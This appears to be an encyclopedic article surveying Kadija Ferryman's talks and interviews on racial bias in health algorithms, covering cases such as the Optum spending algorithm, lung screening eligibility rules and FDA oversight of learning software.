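# Kadija Ferryman's talks, interviews and press comments on racial bias in health AI

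## First talks on bias in health data, 2017 and 2018

Kadija Ferryman is an anthropologist at Johns Hopkins University who studies race, ethics and policy in health technology. She has a bachelor's degree from Yale and a doctorate from the New School for Social Research, and did postdoctoral work at Data & Society, a research institute in New York, according to the institute's profile, *Kadija Ferryman*. She later taught at New York University before joining Johns Hopkins, where she belongs to the Berman Institute of Bioethics and the school of public health.

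Ferryman has often spoken publicly about racial bias in health algorithms, the rules and computer models that turn patient data into a score, a diagnosis or a recommendation. Her first talks on the subject dealt mostly with where the data come from and who is missing from them.

### How health records carry bias into an algorithm

A developer who wants to predict which patients will develop diabetes starts with training data, the past records from which a model learns patterns. These often come from electronic health records, the digital files of diagnoses, tests and treatments that clinics and hospitals keep. The developer takes facts about the patient from each file, such as age, blood pressure and earlier illnesses, and a label, which is the outcome to predict. Here the label is whether a doctor later recorded diabetes. Training software adjusts the weight on each fact until the predictions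 match the labels as closely as possible. The finished model gives a new patient the risk that similar patients had in the past.

The label records whether a doctor has diagnosed the disease, not whether the patient has it. Imagine two groups of 1,000 people each, with 100 diabetics in each group. Doctors have diagnosed 90 of the diabetics in the first group but only 50 in the second, whose members get fewer tests. If the model can distinguish the groups, even indirectly through postcode or type of insurance, it will estimate the average risk at 9 percent in the first and 5 percent in the second, when it is 10 percent in both. More records of the same kind would only make the wrong estimates more precise. Checking the model against those records would not reveal the error either, because they lack the same diagnoses.

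Worse care also distorts the records. If doctors tend to diagnose a group late, its records show the disease mainly in its advanced form, and a model may learn to recognise only that form. MIT Technology Review's *The high tech medicine of the future may be biased* pointed out in 2018 that people without insurance may barely appear in the records at all, since doctors update them when they see patients. The result is called algorithmic bias, meaning systematic error or unequal benefit that a health algorithm produces for some groups.

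Some calculations also use race explicitly. Race correction means adjusting a clinical formula or test result according to the patient's recorded race. Ferryman discussed its use in lung testing in her 2023 interviews.

### The Columbia talk and the report behind it

Ferryman came to the problem of bias in health data through precision medicine, which aims to fit prevention and treatment to a person's genes, environment and way of life. On 30 November 2017, she described her study of the field to a working group at Columbia University, three months before publishing it. Larry Au and Jade H. Tan summarised the talk in *Kadija Ferryman*, written for the university's Center for the Study of Social Difference.

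She sorted the concerns of the experts she had interviewed into two kinds. Embedded bias is already in the data, for instance when a sample of health records leaves out part of the population. Bias in outcome comes from what people do with the results, which may widen existing inequalities. Correcting the data fixes only the first kind. Even a perfectly accurate genetic test would leave other patients further behind if only well-insured patients could get it.

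Ferryman based her argument about ethics on the variety of data used in precision medicine, which includes genomes, health records and data from phone apps and internet-connected medical devices. Scholars of "big data" were already debating bias in such data, and she said bioethics and data ethics could learn from each other. Au and Tan also cover community boards, commercial use of data and public trust, but those themes came from the group's discussion the next day. They attribute one remark from that discussion to Ferryman. Speaking of her seat on an ethics review board, she asked, "Are we the ethical conscience of a project?"

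Ferryman and Pitcan published the full study, *Fairness in Precision Medicine*, in February 2018. It drew on 21 interviews of 45 to 90 minutes each, held from May to September 2017 with biomedical researchers, bioethicists, technologists and patient advocates. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation paid for the work.

Interviewees complained that much of the content of health records exists for billing, and that clinicians often fill it in after the event, fitting what happened to the options the software offers. Jake Marcus, a software engineer, said that doctors disagree about what counts as sepsis and that hospitals differ on when an admission begins. The same entry in two records may therefore describe different things. James Faghmous, a computer scientist, complained of a lack of "data empathy" among analysts who had no experience of how or why their data was collected.

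Recruiting a diverse sample was a point of dispute. Project Baseline, a health study by Google's parent company, was recruiting in Palo Alto, a wealthy Californian city. Paul Glimcher, a New York University neuroscientist running a rival study of New Yorkers, said the project could meet a target for African American participants there and still end up with people unlike most African Americans elsewhere. The project's staff answered that they were recruiting across the Bay Area, in Los Angeles and in North Carolina, and conceded that the sample would not be perfect.

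The concerns about outcomes were more speculative. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan feared that medicine would search for obesity genes and ignore restaurant portion sizes. Lisa Parker, also a bioethicist, imagined governments making housing aid depend on a person's health risks, but acknowledged that this might not be realistic. Others expected patients with little confidence in numbers to benefit less from personalised advice.

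Ferryman and Pitcan say that they collected perceptions of risk and did not identify actual harms, and they tell readers to ask whether any evidence supports each concern. They found interviewees through their own professional networks, spoke to only two patient advocates, and stopped while interviews were still turning up new themes. The report is therefore good evidence of what informed people worried about in 2017, but it does not measure bias or reliably show how often those worries came true. Anyone who works with health records can check the claim that they serve billing, but not Parker's housing scenario. Ferryman and Pitcan called algorithmic bias itself "not a major issue now" but one to consider before it spread, and added that algorithms might also help to detect bias in medical care.

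Ferryman presented the findings to an open-research audience on 2 February 2019, as afternoon keynote speaker at OpenCon Cascadia in Portland, Oregon. According to the abstract in the conference's *Program*, she would relate them to the principles of open research and to health equity, a fair chance for every group to be as healthy as possible. The organisers, not Ferryman, wrote the sharper warnings in OpenCon Cascadia's *Keynote Speaker Highlight* (2019), such as the one about technology making marginalisation more efficient.

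### The National Academies talk on cancer care

On 29 October 2018 Ferryman spoke in Washington at a National Academies workshop on computational methods in cancer care. The two records of the talk are her slides, *The Risks of Bias and Inequities in Precision Oncology Care* (Ferryman, 2018), and the rapporteurs' summary in the National Academies' *Improving Cancer Diagnosis and Care* (2019). She disclosed on her second slide that she received honoraria for serving on the ethics review board of All of Us, the federal programme to collect health data from a million volunteers. She arranged her examples by stage of care, from predicting risk to detecting disease and treating it.

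For risk prediction, she used the example of a genetic test for inherited heart disease. When a laboratory finds an unusual gene variant in a patient, it has to judge whether the variant causes the disease. One check is to look for the variant in a control group of healthy people, because its absence there makes it more suspect. If the control group is almost entirely white, a harmless variant that is common only among Black Americans will look rare, and the laboratory may tell a Black patient that it is dangerous. Arjun Manrai and colleagues documented such errors in 2016, and Ferryman quoted their finding that including even a small number of Black Americans in the control group would probably have prevented them.

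Even a small number of Black controls would probably include someone with the harmless variant. If 2 percent of Black Americans carry it, the chance that 100 Black controls include no carrier is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent, and with 200 controls it falls below 2 percent. This is the firmest of her examples because the mechanism and remedy are known, and laboratories have since acted on it. Brunt and Northrup (2023), in *Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusiveness in Genetic Analysis*, describe five variants linked to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, that geneticists downgraded after finding them more common in Black than in White Americans. Variant databases have also become more reliable in general, according to *ClinVar and HGMD genomic variant classification accuracy has improved over time*.

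On detection, she pointed to image collections for training melanoma algorithms that held few pictures of skin lesions in people of African descent. According to a figure she cited on research, less than 2 percent of the more than 10,000 cancer trials that the National Cancer Institute had funded since 1993 enrolled enough minority participants to meet the government's own goals. Such low enrolment made it hard for the trials to detect whether a drug or algorithm works worse for the people left out, but it does not by itself show that any does.

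Ferryman's treatment example was probably the blood thinner Plavix. Her slide on treatment has no text beyond its heading, and the proceedings do not describe the example. But her reference list includes a 2014 news report on Hawaii's lawsuit against the drug's makers, and nothing else in the list fits the heading. The body has to convert Plavix into an active form, and some patients cannot do this because of genetic differences found particularly in people of East Asian descent. The drug has carried a boxed warning about reduced effectiveness since 2010, according to Fierce Pharma's *Sanofi, Bristol Myers on the hook for $916M*.

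Hawaii accused the companies of misleading marketing. In 2024 a judge found a risk that about 30 percent of patients, particularly non-white ones, might respond poorly to the drug, and ordered the companies to pay $916 million, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Hawaiʻi court orders drug companies to pay $916 million* (2024). The companies disputed the ruling, and their appeal was before the state's Supreme Court in July 2025. If Plavix was her example, it differs from the others in that what matters to the patient is a gene that a laboratory can test for, and race is only a rough guide to who carries it.

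Based on these cases, Ferryman recommended that precision medicine consider its effects on groups as well as on individuals, and do so before the technology spreads. Another speaker, the Johns Hopkins oncologist Otis Brawley, gave an example of how careless comparison of groups can mislead. An analysis of a small subgroup in one trial had suggested that the HIV drug azidothymidine did not work in African Americans, but a closer look showed that the patients had failed to respond because they could not get the drug consistently. His example also supports a second request on Ferryman's slides, to move beyond percentages and ask how and why groups go missing from data. She suggested putting public health researchers or other social scientists on development teams for that purpose. Cost may be an obstacle, since computer scientists had told her that even involving clinicians in preparing the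 data was too expensive.

### The lung screening example

The longest quotation on her slides comes from one of the 21 interviews, with Karriem Watson, who recruits people from minority and underserved communities into clinical research. He said the National Lung Screening Trial enrolled 53,000 people, of whom 4 percent were African American. The American screening guideline was based on this trial and required 30 pack-years of smoking, but many people in the communities he worked with smoked menthols, and less than a pack a day. Most of those he tried to screen did not qualify.

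Ferryman and Pitcan added that people who do not qualify for screening have no scan on file, so later research that relies on screening records will again include too few African Americans.

A pack-year is a pack of 20 cigarettes a day for one year:

pack-years = (cigarettes per day ÷ 20) × years of smoking

Watson's phrase on the slides, "30 packs per year", is a slip for "30 pack-years", since 30 packs in a year is fewer than two cigarettes a day. The 2013 guideline covered people aged 55 to 80 with 30 pack-years. In 2021 the US Preventive Services Task Force, the expert panel responsible for the guideline, lowered the thresholds to age 50 and 20 pack-years, based on a European trial and modelling (Lozier, Fedewa and colleagues, 2021, *Lung Cancer Screening Eligibility and Screening Patterns Among Black and White Adults*). Medicare adopted the lower thresholds in February 2022, with an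 upper age of 77. The table applies the 2013 and 2021 rules, and an alternative that counts only years of smoking, to a 60-year-old who has smoked since the age of 20.

| Cigarettes a day | Pack-years | 2013 rule (30 pack-years) | 2021 rule (20 pack-years) | 20 years of smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | Eligible | Eligible | Eligible |
| 10 | 20 | Excluded | Eligible | Eligible |
| 8 | 16 | Excluded | Excluded | Eligible |

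Under the old rule the ten-a-day smoker would have reached 30 pack-years at 80, the last age at which the guideline applied.

Watson was right about the amount of smoking. *Do Lung Cancer Eligibility Criteria Align with Risk among Blacks and Hispanics?* reports that, among people aged 55 to 77 who had ever smoked, White people averaged 29.5 pack-years, Black people 21.4 and Hispanic people 16.9. These averages do not test his explanation, which was menthol, or show whether the rule was unfair. Lighter smokers might face less danger, and a screening programme could then reasonably exclude them.

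The better test is whether the rule would have admitted people who did get lung cancer. *Pack-Year Smoking History* applied this test in 2024 to a cohort from the American South and found that a gap remained under the reformed 2021 rule. Among patients who still smoked at diagnosis, 61.8 percent of Black patients would have qualified, against 82.4 percent of White patients. Replacing 20 pack-years with 20 years of smoking raised the shares to 92.0 percent for Black patients and 90.6 percent for White patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because these percentages count only people with cancer, a rule that screened everybody would score 100 percent, and the figures do not show how many healthy people the looser rule would send for scans.

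Another option is to replace the single threshold with a model's estimate of each person's risk. Gotkine and Madeiros (2026), in *Risk-Based Strategies Superior to USPSTF Criteria for Lung Cancer Screening*, report that selection by risk is more efficient than the current rule and varies less across racial and ethnic groups. But the models are also biased. Wong (2026), in *Lung cancer screening models show variable performance across populations*, reports that all 16 models compared underestimated the risk of Black participants, and most also underestimated the risk of White participants.

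Eligibility is also only part of the problem. Span (2026) reported in *Years After He Quit Smoking, a Lung Cancer Scan Saved His Life* that only about a quarter of eligible Americans were up to date with screening in August 2026.

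## Comments on AI products and their regulation, 2019 to 2022

In September 2019 Ferryman told Nature that Apple, Google and Amazon were all moving into health care, while some health systems ignored "very basic things" about the quality of care. NYU Tandon, the New York University engineering school where she then taught, published her remarks in *A fairer way forward for AI in health care*, an excerpt from the Nature article. The date comes from a list of her media appearances by the Center for Critical Race and Digital Studies.

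Ferryman said that algorithms learn from existing data, so the companies' tools could entrench or deepen inequalities. The article followed her warning, in the same sentence, with the example that Black people in American emergency rooms are 40 percent less likely than white people to receive pain medication. The figure could be hers or the reporter's.

### The figure on pain medication

The number probably comes from *Racial and ethnic disparities in the management of acute pain* (Lee, Le Saux and colleagues, 2019), which pooled 14 American studies comparing how often adults of different races received a painkiller for acute pain. The studies included 7,070 White and 3,125 Black patients, and eight of them dealt with broken long bones, such as those of the arm or leg. The pooled odds ratio for Black patients receiving a painkiller, relative to White patients, was 0.60 (95 percent confidence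 interval 0.43 to 0.83).

An odds ratio compares odds, and odds are not the same as likelihood:

odds = share who receive the drug ÷ share who do not

Suppose 70 percent of White patients receive a painkiller. Their odds are 70 ÷ 30, or 2.33. Multiplying by 0.60 gives Black patients odds of 1.40, so 58 percent of them receive one. They are then about 17 percent less likely to get the drug, not 40 percent. The ratio of odds is close to the ratio of probabilities only when few patients get the drug, and in emergency rooms most do. In *Racial Disparities in Opioid Analgesia Administration Among Adult Emergency Department Patients*, which covers 7,367 people with abdominal pain, the share was 69 percent. Lee and colleagues made the mistake before Nature did, writing "40% less likely".

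The gap is real, and newer data also show it. Among the patients with abdominal pain, Black patients had an odds ratio of 0.73 for getting any painkiller and 0.62 for getting opioids. Researchers writing in American Nurse examined more than 200,000 emergency visits for pain between 1999 and 2020. Black patients were 25 percent more likely than white patients to get only non-opioid painkillers, although the type and severity of pain did not differ significantly by race.

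The cause is less clear. Lee and colleagues suggested that individual doctors might treat patients of different races alike, while emergency departments with mostly Black or Hispanic patients might give fewer painkillers than others. That would still be unequal care, but retraining doctors to ignore race would not fix it. They also warned that less medication does not always mean less relief, and that more opioids can do harm.

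These studies support the first half of Ferryman's warning, that the records contain unequal treatment, but none of them tested an algorithm. The second half is a prediction about how developers will use those records. A program that learned from past prescriptions how much pain relief to suggest would probably suggest less for Black patients.

### What she wanted from the regulator

Ferryman discussed what to do about such tools in The Human Show's *Kadija Ferryman & Laura Sobola* (2020), a podcast episode of 21 July that also featured Sobola, a consultant on health and data projects. According to the episode notes, Ferryman talked about anthropological frameworks for seeing through power hierarchies and told stories of social scientists working with technical teams. The notes don't give her arguments. Social scientists on such teams can catch the differences in hospitals' record-keeping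 that her 2018 report described.

The two guests also looked ahead to a health technology panel at a conference, probably the one where Ferryman gave her talk on federal policy. The announcement of her talk, Response-ability.tech's *Dr Kadija Ferryman*, is undated, but it links to the July 2020 episode and still places her at New York University, so it probably dates from late 2020 or 2021. According to the announcement, she would argue that recent US guidance on machine learning in medicine, which it does not identify, failed to address how health data reflect inequities, and she would propose changes to prevent "group harms".

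Ferryman (2020) made a similar case in *Addressing health disparities in the Food and Drug Administration's artificial intelligence*, published in September 2020, about a discussion paper from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medical device regulator. The FDA had published the paper in April 2019, on software that keeps learning after it reaches the market. Under the existing rules, a company might need a new review for each significant change. The FDA proposed to agree on many of those changes in advance.

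Under the framework described in *FDA Proposes Regulatory Framework for AI- and Machine Learning-Driven SaMD* (Mulero, 2019), a company would file two documents with its first application, one listing the changes it expected the software to undergo and the other setting out how it would make and test them. If experience with the product called for revising those plans, the FDA could carry out a shorter "focused review". Oversight would continue for as long as the product was in use. The FDA's paper created no new requirements, and the agency acknowledged that it might need new powers from Congress, according to Covington's *FDA Outlines Proposed Framework for Regulating Artificial Intelligence Software* (2019). If the talk was also about this paper, "guidance" was too strong a word for it.

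Ferryman wanted health disparities to count as part of good machine learning practice and of the FDA's review, before and after a product goes on sale. She argued that checks at both stages could help anticipate and reduce harm to groups.

A hypothetical example, not Ferryman's, shows why a single check would not be enough. A model screens 1,000 people who have a disease, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority group. It detects the disease in 837 of the majority patients and 63 of the minority patients, or 90 percent overall. After the software learns from new patients, it detects 855 and 55. A reviewer who saw only the totals would approve the update because the overall rate rose to 91 percent, even though the minority group's rate fell from 63 percent to 55 percent.

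A company asked for separate results may have too few minority patients to produce useful ones. If its trial includes only 30 sick people from the minority and the model finds 27, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 74 to 98 percent. More patients become available once the product is on sale, which favours her second stage, but checks against ordinary medical records would still miss undiagnosed patients.

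The American Medical Association also warned the FDA about bias in its response to the same discussion paper, as Robeznieks reported in *FDA must guard against bias in AI, focus on patient outcomes*. At a public meeting the FDA held in October 2020, officials stressed the need for diverse training data, according to Jercich in *FDA highlights the need to address bias in AI*.

A year later, Pew Charitable Trusts reported in *FDA Review Can Limit Bias Risks in Medical Devices Using Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the FDA could encourage companies to submit results by subgroup but could not require it. Many health AI products were also outside the FDA's authority, so Ferryman's proposal would not have reached them even if the FDA had adopted it in full. Ferryman and Kane still called the governance of these tools "nascent" in *Perspectives on healthcare artificial intelligence policy from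 health equity professionals* (2026).

### Unequal accuracy as a sign of unequal care

By July 2022 Ferryman had moved to Johns Hopkins. In the Discover magazine article *How Bias Can Creep into Health Care Algorithms and Data*, Harrison (2022) reported her suggestion that a biased model could be useful. Harrison paraphrased her as saying that a model's lower accuracy for women and for people with public insurance is an indication that care isn't equitable. Ferryman called AI "almost sort of the starting point" for understanding bias in clinics. She would use uneven accuracy, which a developer would normally treat as a fault in the product, to look for a fault in the hospital. In 2023 she and two co-authors developed this idea into their artifact approach, which studies biased data as evidence of the practices that produced it.

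She pointed to a 2020 study that Harrison does not name. The findings best match *Can AI Help Reduce Disparities in General Medical and Mental Health Care?* (Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi, 2019), although the year is wrong. It could also be one of two works from 2020. *CheXclusion* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found gaps for women and for patients on Medicaid, public insurance for people with low incomes. *Treating health disparities with artificial intelligence* (Chen, Joshi and Ghassemi, 2020), a commentary, argued that algorithms can help identify and correct disparities. Irene Chen and Marzyeh Ghassemi worked on all three, and in 2020 they also wrote a review with Ferryman, *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2020).

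The 2019 study used staff notes from 25,879 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital. A simple statistical model used the 5,000 most frequent words in the notes to predict which patients would die in hospital. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it ranked the one who died as higher risk 84 percent of the time. It made more errors for women than for men, and many more for publicly insured patients than for privately insured ones.

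Unequal care could produce such a gap. If staff listen less to some patients and write less about them, the model has less information about those patients. In *Artificial intelligence can entrench disparities*, a 2018 commentary in The Cancer Letter, Ferryman and a co-author had already warned that bias gets into doctors' notes.

But the second half of the same study doesn't fit this reading well. The researchers trained another model on 4,214 notes from a psychiatric hospital to predict which patients would return within 30 days. This model made errors more often for privately insured patients, and the differences by sex and race could have been due to chance. It would be odd to conclude that the hospital was neglecting its privately insured patients.

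Differences in how often each outcome occurred could also explain both results. Publicly insured patients died more often in intensive care, and privately insured patients returned more often to the psychiatric hospital. If 5 percent of one group and 15 percent of another die, a model that predicts survival for everyone will be wrong three times as often for the second group, even if both received identical care. Public insurance also normally includes Medicare, which mainly covers people over 65, so the comparison may partly be between old and young.

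Chen and colleagues suggested instead that notes predict better for the group that uses a service more regularly, which they took to be publicly insured patients in intensive care and privately insured patients in psychiatry. Their models did worse for those groups, so the results seem to contradict the explanation.

*CheXclusion* is a better test in this respect because it counts missed findings separately from other errors. The researchers trained models on three public collections of chest X-rays, 707,626 images in total, and measured the share of patients with each finding whom the model correctly identified. In the one collection that recorded insurance, the model did worse for women than for men on 10 of 13 findings, and it also did badly for Medicaid patients on 10 of 13. The average gap between the sexes was about 7 percentage points. It fell to 4.5 points when the researchers pooled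 the three collections, which suggests that some of the gap came from how each collection was put together. The pooled model covered fewer findings, though, so the two averages are not quite comparable.

A model can also do worse for a group because its training data include too few members of that group. The Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine's *Bias in Artificial Intelligence* describes how researchers in Argentina varied the share of women in the training images and found that models trained on men did worse on women. In other cases the instrument is at fault. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, miss dangerously low levels about three times as often in Black patients, according to *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine*. That error does reflect unfairness in medicine, but a hospital would not find it by looking for prejudice among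 its staff.

Equal accuracy does not rule out biased care, either. If doctors consistently undertreat a group, their decisions are very predictable, and a model can forecast them with equal accuracy for everyone. A hospital that looked only for gaps in accuracy would then miss the undertreatment. Ferryman's phrase, "starting point", is easier to defend than Harrison's "indication", because a gap is a reason to investigate. Several of the possible explanations are easy to check, for instance by retraining the model with equal numbers from each group or comparing patients with the same underlying risk.

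### The knee X-ray study

Harrison next describes a 2021 study by Emma Pierson and colleagues, not by Ferryman. It began with the known puzzle that Black patients with arthritic knees often report more pain than white patients, a difference doctors tended to attribute to stress or other psychological causes.

Radiologists normally grade the damage they can see on an X-ray. A model trained to reproduce those grades would learn to overlook whatever radiologists overlook. Pierson's team instead trained their model to predict the patient's reported pain from the image. If the model could detect pain that the grades didn't reflect, the X-ray had to contain signs of it.

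The model's predictions accounted for 4.7 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the standard measures did, according to NIHCM's *Racial Bias in Health Care Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Since the predictions can't account for more than the whole gap, the standard measures explained at most about 21 percent of it. Harrison suggests this is because arthritis research relied almost entirely on white patients and doctors may not recognise features more common in Black patients' knees.

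Harrison also writes that the study showed that Black patients' pain "wasn't psychosomatic", which slightly overstates the result. The study linked part of the extra pain to something visible in the knee, but did not establish what causes the rest.

*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* uses the knee study to argue that such systems work best as collaborators, not decision-makers, which is close to Ferryman's view. But Pierson's team could show that the radiologists' grades were missing something because the team could compare them with the patients' own accounts. The intensive care study had only the staff's records and whether the patient died. To find out whether women there received worse care, someone would have to examine the care itself, for example by comparing how long men and women with the same test results waited for treatment.

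## Interviews and policy talks on biased algorithms, 2023

The central example in *Rooting Out AI's Biases*, a Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health magazine article that draws on an interview with Ferryman, is a biased algorithm that American hospitals had used. It chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical bills. Ferryman evidently meant the same algorithm in her October 2023 comments for Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Dispelling Disparities*. On a podcast of 17 April, she discussed the "double-edged sword" of medical algorithms with the physician Josh Sharfstein, according to the episode description (Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health, 2023), which gives none of her arguments.

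Ferryman told the magazine that people in health care accepted that algorithms could be biased in criminal justice, but replied that medicine was different because "we are trying to help people". Her 2018 report had collected worries and had not identified a biased product, so the magazine goes too far in presenting the study of the spending algorithm as confirmation of her findings.

### The algorithm that predicted spending

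The algorithm came from Optum, a company owned by UnitedHealth Group. Hospitals used it to select patients for programmes that gave people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), published in Science, exposed its racial bias.

The algorithm took in a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs, but not race. It was trained to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year, which was used as a proxy for illness. Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the programme, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

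The researchers asked whether Black and White patients with the same score had the same average outcome. For a score R and an outcome Y, an unbiased algorithm satisfies:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same spending. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate forecast of spending underestimated how ill Black patients were.

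Ferryman explained that the algorithm lacked "the context that health care expenditure has a racial bias". She said spending was a good proxy for illness in some groups and a poor one in others. Her account of the study is accurate. She made the point more generally in October, when she told Johns Hopkins Medicine that AI is good at recognising patterns but the data may contain "patterns that we may not have context for".

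Both articles oversimplify the study by attributing the bias to Black people spending less on health care, or having less spent on them. In this hospital Black patients cost more on average than White patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were sicker. They cost less only when compared with equally sick White patients, so a developer who checked only the overall averages would not have noticed the problem.

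The magazine also writes that the algorithm recommended half as much care for individual Black patients. The study actually measured the share of automatic places that went to Black patients. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two were equally ill. This raised the Black share from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The magazine says the algorithm was trained on the roughly 50,000 records, but the company had trained it on national data.

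Changing the label removed most of the bias. When the researchers trained their own models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group under a model that predicted total cost and 26.7 percent under one that predicted active chronic conditions. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

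That was a test, and the researchers described putting an improved version into use as a goal. The magazine doesn't report whether Optum did so. According to the magazine, Optum called the conclusion misleading, saying that spending was only one of many data elements and that the doctor's expertise mattered most. But doctors had corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that picked patients at random within each score band.

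It is unclear whether hospitals still use the spending version in 2026, but the wider problem persists. Obermeyer discussed it again in June on the KFF podcast *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026). In November, Runquist (2026) wrote in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* that health systems were adopting AI faster than they were building the governance needed to detect inequity.

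### Her doubts about three remedies

One common proposal is to publish the algorithm's code. Ferryman asked "how many clinicians are really going to be able to understand that code", and whether such transparency was useful. Doctors using Optum's algorithm made few corrections, which supports her doubts, although they had patients' records to look at but no explanation of the score.

Her objection is weaker against other kinds of disclosure. Karandeep Singh, then at the University of Michigan, studied a widely used model for predicting sepsis and found that it counted receiving antibiotics as a warning sign. Doctors give antibiotics to treat sepsis, so the model was partly detecting what they already suspected. The vendor had not disclosed this. Singh told the magazine that he wanted to know what an algorithm predicts, which facts it uses, and whose data the developers used to train and test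 it. A clinician could understand this without reading code. In the Optum case, disclosing that the score predicted spending would have been enough to raise the question.

Another proposal is to adjust a model until it treats groups equally. Ferryman warned that this can lower overall accuracy, and that improving a model for one group can make it worse for others. In a hypothetical example, a model finds 90 of 100 skin cancers in White patients and 70 of 100 in Black patients. A developer could equalise the rates by lowering the threshold for Black patients until the model finds 90 of their cancers too, though this would also cause more false alarms. Or the developer could raise the threshold for White patients until the model finds only 70 of theirs, a method known as levelling down, which equalises the rates without helping either group.

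Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford told the magazine that the easiest way to equalise accuracy tends to involve levelling down. He criticised companies that sell simple fairness fixes, which he said could introduce "a lot of avoidable harm". The magazine's claim that mathematical equality always requires some levelling down isn't true if the developer wants only equal detection rates. Levelling down becomes hard to avoid when the developer also insists on equal false alarm rates.

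The Optum repair avoided this trade-off by changing what the model predicted. Patients in the top group of the hospital model that predicted chronic conditions accounted for 12.1 percent of total spending, compared with 16.5 percent for the model that predicted costs. But they had 14.8 percent of the chronic conditions, compared with 10.5 percent for the cost model. For a programme meant to help sick people, this made the predictions more accurate as well as fairer.

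Ferryman also had doubts about building a separate model for each racial group. She asked which one a doctor should use for a patient who is both Black and Latino. Each model would also have fewer patients to learn from, which would hurt the smallest groups most.

Rama Chellappa, an engineer at Johns Hopkins, was more optimistic. He thought bias could mostly be fixed with more representative data, more transparency and adjustments to models. Elizabeth Chin, a biostatistician there, replied that the critical data may not exist, because nobody can collect hospital data from people who never go to hospital. The Optum study gives some support to both Chellappa and Ferryman. The fault was simple to fix, but finding it took outside researchers who had the scores, the bills and the patients' test results, and few people outside a company ever get all three.

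### The multiple sclerosis example

Ferryman instead proposed looking for bias at every stage of a product's life. She illustrated this with an imaginary algorithm for diagnosing multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system damages the nerves.

The developer begins by finding out who already goes undiagnosed. Ferryman's reason for this step was that "the social problems we have are part of the medical evidence, too". The magazine says doctors tend to underdiagnose the disease in minority groups, though it cites no study.

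The next step is to check the training data. If the records show few Black patients with the disease, the model may give Black patients low risk scores. As a possible correction, Ferryman suggested that "we calibrate it to have more false positives". Some healthy people would then have unnecessary tests, which she considered better than missing the disease.

The invented figures below illustrate the trade-off. Of 1,000 patients from an underdiagnosed group, 50 have multiple sclerosis. The model refers every patient whose estimated risk is above the threshold.

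| Threshold | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent risk | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| 5 percent risk | 42 | 8 | 150 |

The lower threshold finds 12 more patients and sends 100 more healthy people for tests, about eight for each extra case. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the tests involve and how much an earlier diagnosis helps. Many patients would probably accept those odds for a scan, but they might not for a lumbar puncture.

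Two difficulties remain. If the developer lowers the threshold only for minority patients, someone has to decide who belongs to the minority, which was her own objection to separate models. Lowering it for everyone avoids that decision but produces many more false alarms. Also, a correct flag for a patient whom doctors never diagnosed will look like a false alarm in the records, so the developer needs a test group in which everyone had the same examination.

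Ferryman's next stage was to test the model on as diverse a group as possible, which would help only if the developer did so. After release, she wanted periodic reviews to check the model for bias and to see whether it was reducing existing disparities in the area or making them worse. The check on disparities addresses what she had called bias in outcome in her 2017 talk.

### The National Academies slides

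The slides for Ferryman's talk on ethics, policy and governance, *Mitigating Racial and Ethnic Bias in Clinical Algorithms*, are undated but almost certainly come from a talk she gave remotely on 25 July 2024. The National Academies' *Workshop on Diagnosis in the Era of Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists that talk under exactly the same title. The National Academies also held a workshop on race-based algorithms on 6 July 2023, but its *Public Meeting Agenda* (2023) does not list her.

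According to the agenda from the Doris Duke Foundation (2023), one of the hosts, Ferryman presented at a Washington symposium on race in clinical algorithms on 27 June 2023. Her session was about the difficulty of retiring harmful algorithms. The agenda does not record what she said. The head of guidelines at the American Thoracic Society, which had just changed its advice on lung tests, also presented in the session.

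Ferryman's slides discuss that change under ethics. Under policy, they summarise research on the records of AI devices and interviews about obstacles to using health AI, including limited financial incentives. Under governance, they list options for action, including hospital committees, ethics review boards, regulators, anti-discrimination law and outside groups such as the Coalition for Health AI.

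She concluded by asking researchers to find out whether two common proposals, documents that describe a model and its data and audits that check for bias, affect patients' health. According to the summary in the National Academies' *Diagnosis in the Era of Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she also warned about collecting more social information on patients, because clinicians disproportionately ask minority patients about drug use. She wanted communities to have a say in which questions the forms include. She suggested investigating why data are biased or missing before discarding them or filling in the gaps, which is the core of the artifact approach.

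### Race correction in lung tests

A lung function test compares the air a patient can breathe out with the amount predicted for a healthy person of the same age, height and sex. For many years, laboratories cut the predicted lung volumes by 10 to 15 percent for patients of African or Asian ancestry, according to *Ethnicity corrections in pulmonary function test reports* (Hughes, 2024). Newer equations from 2012 included race directly.

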